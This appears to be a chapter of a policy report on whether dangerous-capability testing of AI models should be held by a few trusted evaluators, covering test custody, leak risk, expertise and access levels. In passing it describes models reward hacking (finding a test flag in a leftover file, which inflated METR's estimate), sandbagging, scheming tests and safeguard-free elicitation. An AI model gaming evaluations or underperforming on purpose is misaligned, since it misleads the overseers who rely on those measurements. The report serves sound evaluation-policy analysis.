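# Should dangerous-capability evaluation of AI be concentrated in a few trusted bodies?

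## What would consolidating dangerous-capability evaluation mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that build the models, run these tests themselves before a release, and many also let outside bodies run them. The same small group of nonprofits, companies and government institutes does much of this outside testing for different developers. The question is whether the work should stay with a few trusted evaluators, move into still fewer hands, or spread out.

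*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the idea, written by researchers at several AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and proposes a different kind of test for each. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, the ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. Its examples of extreme harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. A capability test is therefore meant to find the most a model could do, which typical use is a poor guide to.

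### From threat to verdict: an invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and worries that a criminal group of ordinary skill could use it to hold a hospital to ransom, by getting from one infected office computer to the patient-records server and locking the records. An evaluator has to turn this threat into something measurable and decide, before anyone sees a score, what result would be alarming. The evaluator might set the line at $2,500. If the model can complete the attack at an expected cost below that, the evaluator will conclude that such a group has gained a serious new ability. The assessments that the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own association, describes follow the same order. They test for capabilities that the developer specified in advance, and the developer uses the findings in deciding what to do next.

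The evaluator then builds the task. Its engineers set up a replica of a hospital network, with twenty machines and no connection to the outside world, and place a secret string of characters on the records server. A model that reports the string has presumably reached the server. Security specialists call this format capture the flag, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls it invaluable for finding out whether a model can produce attacks of expert quality. A written quiz about hacking would cost far less to make, but a model can pass a quiz and still fail to carry out an attack. The engineers also solve the task themselves to confirm that it can be solved, and they store the solution securely.

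The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most the model can do through prompts, tools, training or the removal of safeguards. The version that customers use would probably refuse the task, so the developer supplies one without safeguards. The evaluator adds ordinary security tools and a harness, the software that passes the model its task, runs its commands and tracks its progress. The evaluator also sets a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. These choices can decide the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on long cyber exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the session grew. It also cites UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which saw performance rise by up to 59% when it raised the budget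 from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with performance still rising at the larger budget.

In the invented test, the model gets twenty attempts at $900 each and reports the string in eight of them, an apparent success rate of 40%. Reviewers read the logs before anyone announces that rate. They find that in two of the eight runs the model never reached the server, but found the string in a set-up file that an engineer had forgotten to delete. Evaluators call this reward hacking. If the reviewers count those two runs as failures, the success rate falls to 6 in 20, or 30%. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so the correction raises it from $900/0.4 = $2,250 to $900/0.3 = $3,000, which moves it across the line.

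METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking. Reviewers also have to look for refusals, unsolvable tasks, answers the model had already seen in its training data, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

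Two people could still reach different verdicts from the same logs. One might clear the model because $3,000 is on the safe side of the threshold. Another might notice that the success rate was still climbing when the budget ran out, so 30% is only a lower bound, and that a group able to pay for five attempts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success. The developer usually decides whether to delay the release, strengthen safeguards or release the model as normal, with the evaluator's verdict as one input.

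### Four functions

The hospital test took four kinds of work: writing it, keeping its dangerous parts, running it on a model that the public could not use, and judging the result. One organisation can do all four, but it doesn't have to. Consolidation means that a small number of evaluators come to do this work, whether or not anyone planned it, and it can affect each of the four separately.

Writing a test means choosing the threat, building the tasks and fixing the scoring. This requires people who understand real attacks, but not access to a secret model. Any number of bodies can use a test once it exists, so it is easy to overlook how few may be writing the tests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the British government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both used SOLVE, a framework for vetting cyber risks from the security company Irregular, and that OpenAI cited Irregular's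 evaluations in its documentation for four models.

Custody includes holding hazardous material, such as the replica network and its solution in the hospital case. In biology, the material may be a set of questions and expert answers that amounts to an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. Custody also protects the measurement, even when the content is harmless, because tasks that circulate in public end up in training data. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to prefer private or newly built tasks.

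Privileged access is access beyond what customers get, for example to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, internal documents or staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model itself into three grades. An evaluator with black-box access can query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system, including the ability to train it further. The number of bodies that can run tests requiring privileged access depends on how many the developer lets in, even if more would be competent to run them.

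An organization can judge dangerous-capability tests without running them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. METR (2025) reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

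Concentration can thus be high in one function and low in another, and counting organisations will not show which. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise in which UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia ran cyber tests on two open-source models. All three used the same two public test sets, Cybench and Intercode, and the version of Cybench came from the US government's testing centre. Using common tests suited the exercise's purpose, which was to improve methods. But the three sets of results are not independent checks on a model's cyber ability, because a faulty Cybench task could mislead all three governments at once.

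A long list of evaluators can also hide the opposite problem, that no two of them examined the same thing. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. A specialist in one of these fields is not equipped to catch a mistake in another. The list also doesn't show how thoroughly each evaluator could test the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a company that tests for scheming, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two evaluators provide independent checks only to the extent that they examine the same question with different tests, adequate access and their own judgement.

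### The present circle

Five private bodies come up most often. METR is a research nonprofit that tests how far models can work autonomously and whether they can do AI research. It accepts no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a formal public purpose. It tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims the developer did not intend, and it also makes a product for monitoring AI agents. Transluce is an independent nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave. It recently tested whether models act differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company that runs controlled simulations of cyber misuse. SecureBio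 is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the evaluators that have worked with model versions without safeguards.

Two government institutes also evaluate dangerous capabilities. UK AISI measures what models can do inside simulated networks and tries to break the models' safeguards. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of NIST, the standards institute of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was called CAISI until an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout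 the executive branch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access.

Developers use many of the same outside evaluators. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* lists work on several generations of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes its 2025 clients as "all major labs".

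### Who decides that an evaluator is trusted

No standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko wrote in September 2026, so evaluators have no recognised qualification to earn. Developers make most of the decisions about outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave another developer a score of 25% for outside vetting of its test protocols, and called for named organisations and criteria for expertise in place of input "as deemed appropriate". When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, in many cases it kept the right to approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look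 independent at all* (2026).

METR's record suggests how much outside evaluators depend on developers inviting them. Of the fifteen evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve were produced in partnership with the developer. The three produced without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download.

Governments have begun to set their own terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire their own third-party auditor every year to check their compliance. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but at the time it disclosed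 neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Reputation also concentrates the work among a few evaluators. A developer that needs a cyber test in a hurry will probably call the company whose work already appears in its competitors' documentation, and that job gives the company another reference. A small circle can form this way without anyone planning it, which is what "drift" means in "by design or by drift".

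### The claims and the alternatives

There are four arguments for consolidation. Test material can itself be dangerous, and it can leak from fewer places if fewer organisations hold it. Few people can design and interpret these tests, and spreading them across many small evaluators would leave each with too few. Developers can give access to their most sensitive systems more safely when only a handful of bodies with proven security need it. Common methods make results comparable and leave less room for evaluator shopping, where a developer picks the evaluator most likely to give a favourable result.

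There are three arguments against consolidation. Evaluators who share tests and assumptions may all make the same mistake (correlated error). If many developers and governments rely on one evaluator, a single fault there can disable or mislead several checks at once (common-cause failure). A small group of evaluators may also be easier to capture, so that it favours the interests of those it examines or of those who control it.

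The following chapters test these claims against four arrangements. With one body, a single institute, most likely public, performs all four functions for every developer. With a small circle, which is roughly what exists now, developers or governments admit a few evaluators, and each does most of the work in its own field. In an open market, any competent organisation may offer evaluations and developers choose among them. This is one way to reach the "rich ecosystem" of auditors that Shevlane and colleagues called the ideal in 2023.

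In a divided system, the number of organizations can be chosen separately for each function. For the hospital test, one custodian might keep the replica network and its solution, while a dozen university groups write rival tests of the same threat. Two or three evaluators with privileged access would run the tests, and a panel that had no part in building or running them would give the verdict.

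## Does the danger of the test material call for few evaluators?

One argument for having few evaluators is that any organisation that holds hazardous test material could leak it. The strength of this argument depends on what the material contains and who needs to see it.

### What an evaluator has to lock up

A single question usually reveals little, but a complete set shows where experts expect an attacker to get stuck, and answer keys are worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its examples of hazardous detail are how to acquire a weapon, how to accomplish a critical part of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. It also shows how a question might be reported safely. The sample question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen and the trait blacked out, and the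 sample answer leaves out about 600 words of procedure and 450 on containment. A reader can still tell what kind of task it was and that it was of medium difficulty for the set.

A transcript of a successful run is an answer key written by the model. Evaluators can't know beforehand how hazardous a transcript will be, because a question that gets nonsense from a weak model may get a usable procedure from a strong one. In the invented hospital test, the logs of the six real successes record an attack step by step. If the replica network ran the same software as real hospitals, those steps might also work against them.

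Elicitation methods can do wider damage. An answer about one pathogen helps only with that pathogen, but a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a training recipe that removes them, may give anyone who can use that model access to all the knowledge it contains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

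The version of the model without safeguards is the most powerful item on the list, but evaluators can test it through the developer's servers without holding a copy. The developer can then cut off access if something goes wrong, which is impossible once someone has stolen an answer key or a copy of the model.

Evaluators also keep harmless tests secret, to keep them out of training data. Human test-takers can spoil a test too, if they find its questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that a few participants found questions from two public test sets posted in full online, and that the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early as a result.

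This second reason for secrecy is a weak argument for having few evaluators. A leaked test of this sort no longer gives a valid measurement, but its writers can replace it. If twenty groups each keep a private test, a leak spoils one and leaves nineteen, whereas a leak of a single shared test spoils the measurement for everyone. Sharing each test with few people protects the measurement, however many organisations write tests.

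The two reasons may become harder to separate. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models. The tasks that still do are difficult, and models' recent gains have come mostly on tasks that experts think are relevant to real-world risks. If evaluators have to keep moving towards such tasks to learn anything, more of their test material will be dangerous as well as perishable.

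### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose n organisations hold copies of the same hazardous file, and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for two assumed values of p.

| Holders | p = 2%, one year | p = 2%, five years | p = 0.3%, one year | p = 0.3%, five years |
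|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | 6% | 26% |

At 2%, going from three holders to twenty turns an unlikely event into one to expect within a few years. This is the simplest form of the custody argument, and its assumptions don't all bias the result in the same direction.

The formula assumes that every holder is equally secure, but a small group would presumably consist of the most secure organisations. Suppose three strong organisations each have a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, and seventeen weaker ones each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one leak is 1.5% if only the three hold the material and 59% if all twenty do. Unequal security therefore makes the case for restriction stronger than the table suggests. But the table also shows that twenty holders at 0.3% are about as safe as three at 2%. A demanding security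 standard could therefore reduce the risk as much as excluding seventeen organisations, if all twenty could meet it.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent. Holders that use the same cloud company or contractor will tend to have leaks at the same time, which makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. The number of people with access is sometimes a better measure of risk than the number of organisations. An institute where two hundred people can open the file may be a greater risk than five groups where four people each can.

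The most doubtful assumption is that p, the chance of a breach at each body, stays the same as the number of bodies, n, falls. A hostile intelligence service would have reason to put far more effort into breaching a single archive of biological, chemical and cyber tests than into breaching any one of twenty small collections. Merging three archives that each have a 2% chance of a breach makes a leak more likely if the merged archive's chance is above 6%.

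Having fewer evaluators would also make each leak larger. The formula applies when evaluators hold copies of the same file, but evaluators who write their own tests hold different material. If twenty groups each hold a different twentieth of the material, there is still a 33% chance each year that something leaks, but the expected loss is 2% of the material, the same as if one group held all of it. If any one of the twenty parts would be enough to cause a catastrophe, the number of leaks matters more than their size, and fewer holders are safer. But if the parts are modest hazards that become serious in combination, it may be safer to keep them apart.

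### When any holder can publish

Material can also get out because someone decides in good faith that the public ought to have it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem in general terms. In the paper's model, several people want what is best for everyone, and each can take some action, such as publishing a discovery. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. One person's decision is enough, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group. In a group of evaluators, disclosure therefore depends on the member who is most optimistic about its safety.

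As with leaks, the risk of harmful publication grows with the number of people who could cause it. Suppose publishing has a true value of −1, meaning that it does harm, and each person's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly judge publication worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. This bias towards publishing comes entirely from the rule that any one person can act, since nobody in the model is reckless or self-interested and nobody's estimate leans towards publishing.

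One of their historical cases is close to this subject. In the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy was keeping nuclear policy out of public view, and they accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb. Restricting the secret to a few holders did not prevent publication, because the journalists worked out the mechanism without being given the secret.

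Reducing the number of holders weakens the curse, but Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend it as a remedy. They suggest that people share their evidence before deciding, discount their own optimistic estimates, or defer to a group decision. Discounting doesn't require communication. In one version of their model, a person who knows that one other could also act should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, similarly argues that the curse doesn't afflict all agents, because people who know how fallible they are will hold back.

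Deciding jointly can prevent more errors than limiting access to a few people. Under the same assumptions, a single custodian will wrongly publish 16% of the time, and at least one of five people who each decide alone will do so 58% of the time. If the five take a majority vote and abide by it, the error rate falls to about 3%, because three of them have to be wrong together. This requires their errors to be independent, but it shows that consolidation is a crude fix for this problem, since it excludes the people who might publish too readily along with those who could have corrected the custodian.

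Such rules already exist. Bostrom and colleagues describe a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice about them. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum publishes material on AI and biology only after careful review by domain experts. But a joint rule does not prevent theft, for which the only remedies are fewer copies and better security. It also binds only those who accept it, and deferring to national law may just shift the problem to countries, so that the most permissive one decides.

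A rule can also be too strict. If every holder has to consent before anything is released, the most nervous one decides, and in the five-person example a disclosure worth making would be blocked 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They also concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession.

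For evaluators, the answer to both worries depends on what someone wants to publish. A majority should be able to stop the release of a working procedure, because it can't be undone. Reporting that a model passed a test of its ability to produce such procedures helps an attacker much less, and may be the warning the public most needs. A rule that covered both would also give the circle of evaluators control over these warnings.

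### How evaluators handle the material now

The most common way to avoid the custody problem is to leave dangerous material out of the test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as proxies for hazardous knowledge. Domain experts flagged sensitive questions, and the team removed them immediately. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls. Anyone can hold the resulting questions, so there is no need to limit the number of holders.

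A proxy test measures something other than the dangerous capability itself. *SciHazard* (2026) objects that existing tests of this kind measure factual recall rather than misuse scenarios. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) accepts that WMDP's biology questions don't directly evaluate a model's capabilities for biological harm, which may also depend on interpreting images or using tools. It adds that the question set is known to be gameable. A low score on background knowledge is therefore some reassurance, but a high score doesn't show that the model could guide someone through an attack.

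Other test writers withhold some or all of their questions. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers and governments, wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts for its FORTRESS test and published 500 of them. FORTRESS tests safeguards and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describes an internal benchmark of benign and restricted biology and chemistry queries that the company developed with SecureBio.

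Scale and its government partner, CAISSI, unveiled DualChem, a withheld test, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The government chose chemistry. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dual-use, and the researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

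These are Scale's own figures, and FedScoop reports no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say how alarming 67% is. The finding about refusals is more informative because it needs no such comparison. Scale's stated reason for secrecy is that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so a government needs tests the models have never seen. This argument from spoiled measurement justifies withholding the questions, but it would apply equally to ten such tests in ten institutions.

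The biological study by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Scale and SecureBio, gives a closer look at the custody of test material. They gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult problems from eight test sets, some public and some private. Some participants used several AI models and others used only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy was over 17% with them, compared with about 5% without. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 0.277, novices without it scored 0.051, and experts with only the internet scored 0.222. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

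All of this was on screen, so it doesn't show what novices could do in a laboratory, and the models date from 2025. There was one exception to the pattern. On a long virology design task, the models gave no advantage (0.534 with them, 0.582 without). The team suspects this is because it had given every participant the key published paper. If so, the hard part for a novice was knowing which paper to read, and a test question that names the paper might be hazardous even though the paper is public.

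Within one project, different groups had access to the questions, the answers and the conclusions. Dozens of people had to see the questions, but even the team members who collected the data had no access to the answer keys for the private sets. Each test had a code name, mainly to prevent cheating. The publication gives aggregate results and omits operational detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is an attention hazard, meaning that people can learn from it where to look, but they argue that concealing it would hinder safeguards.

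For nuclear weapons, American law already limits who can hold the test material, regardless of AI policy on evaluators in general. It treats information on weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so a group without clearances can test only for less sensitive knowledge. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, which presumably leaves the most sensitive nuclear questions to other parts of the government.

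### Checking work that few may see

Secrecy harms science because outsiders can't check a test they can't read for wrong answers, trivial questions or careless scoring. WMDP's biology questions were public, so outsiders could examine them and learn that they were gameable. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports often omit basic details of method, which prevents others from replicating the results. In one case OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. That may well have improved it, but others can follow such a change only if the developer documents it. People under intense time pressure from commercial deadlines also make mistakes that a second reader might catch.

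Much of this secrecy has nothing to do with the danger of the test material. The standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose has 28 criteria, and reporting most of them would not help an attacker. These include the number of questions, the version of the model, the safeguards in force during the test, the agreement between graders and the score that would have counted as alarming. An evaluator can publish all of these while keeping every answer secret, so developers can't cite biosecurity as a reason to omit them.

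For the remainder, the usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information into what the public should see, what only trusted expert networks should see, and what should stay private. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much harmful biomedical detail models reveal under pressure, promises to publish its scoring rubric, its analysis code and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 core scenarios, but restricts access to material with operational detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that readers' security clearance or legal mandate could determine how much they see.

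Tiers only determine who can see what, so someone outside the original team still has to read the restricted part to detect a weak method. McCaslin and colleagues would have the developer give the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement would then appear in the public report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would go further by giving vetted replicators the prompts, the records of test runs or even the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Where even that is too risky, researchers would register the restriction and the reason for it, then release the material once the danger had passed. Such releases could be quite common, because an answer key loses most of its danger once any freely downloadable model can produce the answers.

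A second reviewer has to be free to say that the test is bad. Confirming only that the omitted details exist is worth little, and McCaslin and colleagues note that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation behind it is highly flawed. One useful safeguard, proposed in an opinion article in Financial Express, is to have an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, while keeping the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any material disagreement on the record. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference let authors mention some restricted evidence, but not use it as the basis for a claim that a model is "below threshold".

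The second reviewer adds to the risk of a leak. With p at 2%, going from one holder to two raises the yearly chance from 2% to 4%, and going from three to four raises it from 6% to 8%. A reviewer who reads the files on the custodian's premises and takes no copy adds less. The added risk seems worth taking to find out whether a test works, particularly if a government is going to rely on it. So taking the danger of the material seriously doesn't require relying on a single body that nobody else can check.

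The danger of the test material is an even weaker reason to limit who judges the results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the Beam model's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning the models that anyone can already download. Its evidence includes knowledge questions that exclude anything too sensitive for public release. A critic could reply that such questions can't support so confident a conclusion, that the baseline is itself too dangerous, or that the practical barriers on which the verdict partly relies are falling. The critic could make any of these objections without seeing a hazardous file. Some verdicts do depend on hazardous material, such as whether a procedure written by a model would work. In those cases a few people with clearance have to read the transcript, but they could come from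 several institutions, and only one of those needs to keep it.

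## Do scarce experts and access to models call for few evaluators?

Even if test material were harmless, an evaluator would need to spend a lot before producing its first result. It must hire specialists, get security clearances for some of them, set up secure computers and negotiate terms with each developer. The economic case for few evaluators starts from these costs. The shortage of specialists strengthens that case, because a team with too few of them may fail to get a model to show what it can do.

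### Costs before the first result

Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year on core staff, secure computing and legal work, plus $500,000 on each model it tests. If it tests twelve models, the average cost is $1 million per model. If four such evaluators each test three of those models instead, the average rises to $2.5 million and the total rises from $12 million to $30 million. The extra $18 million pays for no additional tests or cross-checking, because only one evaluator tests each model.

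Each evaluator also needs an agreement with every developer it works with, so covering five developers takes five agreements for one evaluator and twenty for four. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on the structure and negotiation of a single assessment of four developers, which also required a private report for each company. Developers have to spend staff time on safeguards and supervision for every outside team, and Charnock and colleagues note that some developers may have nobody with experience of this work. They suggest standard protocols and a dedicated liaison, which would make it easier to admit each additional evaluator.

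Security clearances are a smaller obstacle to having many evaluators than they may seem. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private bodies struggle to build tests from classified material on a large scale, and can't use the most sensitive material at all. But they also warn against overestimating how many tests need classified material. Much of the testing for biological risk measures how well a model gives guidance on methods or solves laboratory problems, and nobody needs a clearance to write such questions.

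The shortage of people is harder to overcome. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of leading developers and the evaluators they hire. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the work itself creates the shortage, because few people combine deep knowledge of a field, judgement that is hard to write down as rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. It also argues that ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because they mostly produce easy and medium questions, which can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

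A shortage of experts limits the number of excellent test writers, but it doesn't directly limit the number of organisations that employ them. A hundred experts could work in one institute or in ten. Scarcity favours one institute only if the experts work better together than apart, which is plausible for some dangerous-capability tests. A virologist may need an engineer to build the test harness, and the engineer needs the virologist to judge whether an answer would work. If every team needs two virologists who understand AI models, and only six exist, there can be at most three teams.

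### Why a weak test gives false reassurance

When a team fails to draw out a capability, the result looks the same as if the model didn't have it. In the hospital test, a model that can't reach the records server scores zero out of twenty, and so does a capable model whose harness loses track of the network halfway through.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they use more tokens, and these are often the tasks that matter most. UK AISI built a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator that could afford only 10 million would have reported that every model failed. Even 100 million tokens were probably too few to show the full ability of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that UK AISI tested on its simulated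 networks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, newer models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so an underfunded evaluator will miss more with each generation.

Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Here q₁ is the chance that the test elicits the harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the chance that it does so if the model is acceptably safe.

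Suppose the evidence so far makes it equally likely that a model is dangerous or safe, and that reviewers catch every false success, so q₀ is zero. If the model is dangerous, a strong team would discover this 90% of the time, so a report that it found nothing lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 9%. A weak team would discover it only 20% of the time, so the same report from a weak team lowers the probability only to 44%. It would take eleven weak teams, working independently and all finding nothing, to provide as much reassurance as the strong one.

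The same arithmetic shows when splitting a strong team does harm. The original team misses the danger 10% of the time. Two independent halves will do as well together if each has a 68% chance of finding it alone, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. If each half has a 50% chance, both will miss it 25% of the time. The case for keeping a team whole therefore depends on how much skill it loses when halved, and nobody seems to have measured this for dangerous-capability tests.

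More testing is a poor substitute for skill. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a dangerous model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand from a fixed list, and a safe model half as often. It would take about 4,400 of those prompts to provide as much evidence as a single campaign that elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Skill also means telling the two kinds of model apart, because a campaign that succeeds against 90% of both provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

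All this applies to tests that find no dangerous capability. If a two-person team gets a model to complete a real attack, and others can reproduce it, the team's size doesn't matter. Small teams can therefore warn of a dangerous capability even when they aren't equipped to rule one out. Large teams may not be able to rule one out either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to show that a model lacks a given harmful capability.

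How strong an evaluation team has to be also depends on which attacker it is imitating. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits the developer to matching its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75% and asked for more detail on what those resources were and how much computing power went into extra training. Many security companies could probably make a fair attempt at imitating a criminal group of ordinary skill, as in the hospital test. Few evaluators could match a hostile state, so the scarcity argument is strongest for that threat.

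Academic research gives some idea of what widely dispersed testing looks like when nobody guarantees access or budgets. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in applied fields such as medicine and law. In the 12,668 papers they could score, the median model trailed the best one publicly available at the time by 10.45 points on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. Only about a fifth of the papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on.

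The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests. Estimated dates may inflate the larger figure, or more careful researchers may be more likely both to state their dates and to use better models. Few of these papers concern dangerous capabilities, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim to know why researchers chose the models they did. They propose that funders pay for access to better models and make grants conditional on proper reporting. If that worked, it would raise the quality of testing without reducing the number of testers.

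### Three levels of access

A skilled team can still miss a capability if the developer gives the team too little access. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries only, but with versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Hazardous topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, basic statements about the developer's own tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance, mostly about obvious dangers |
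| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Operating settings, detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards hold |
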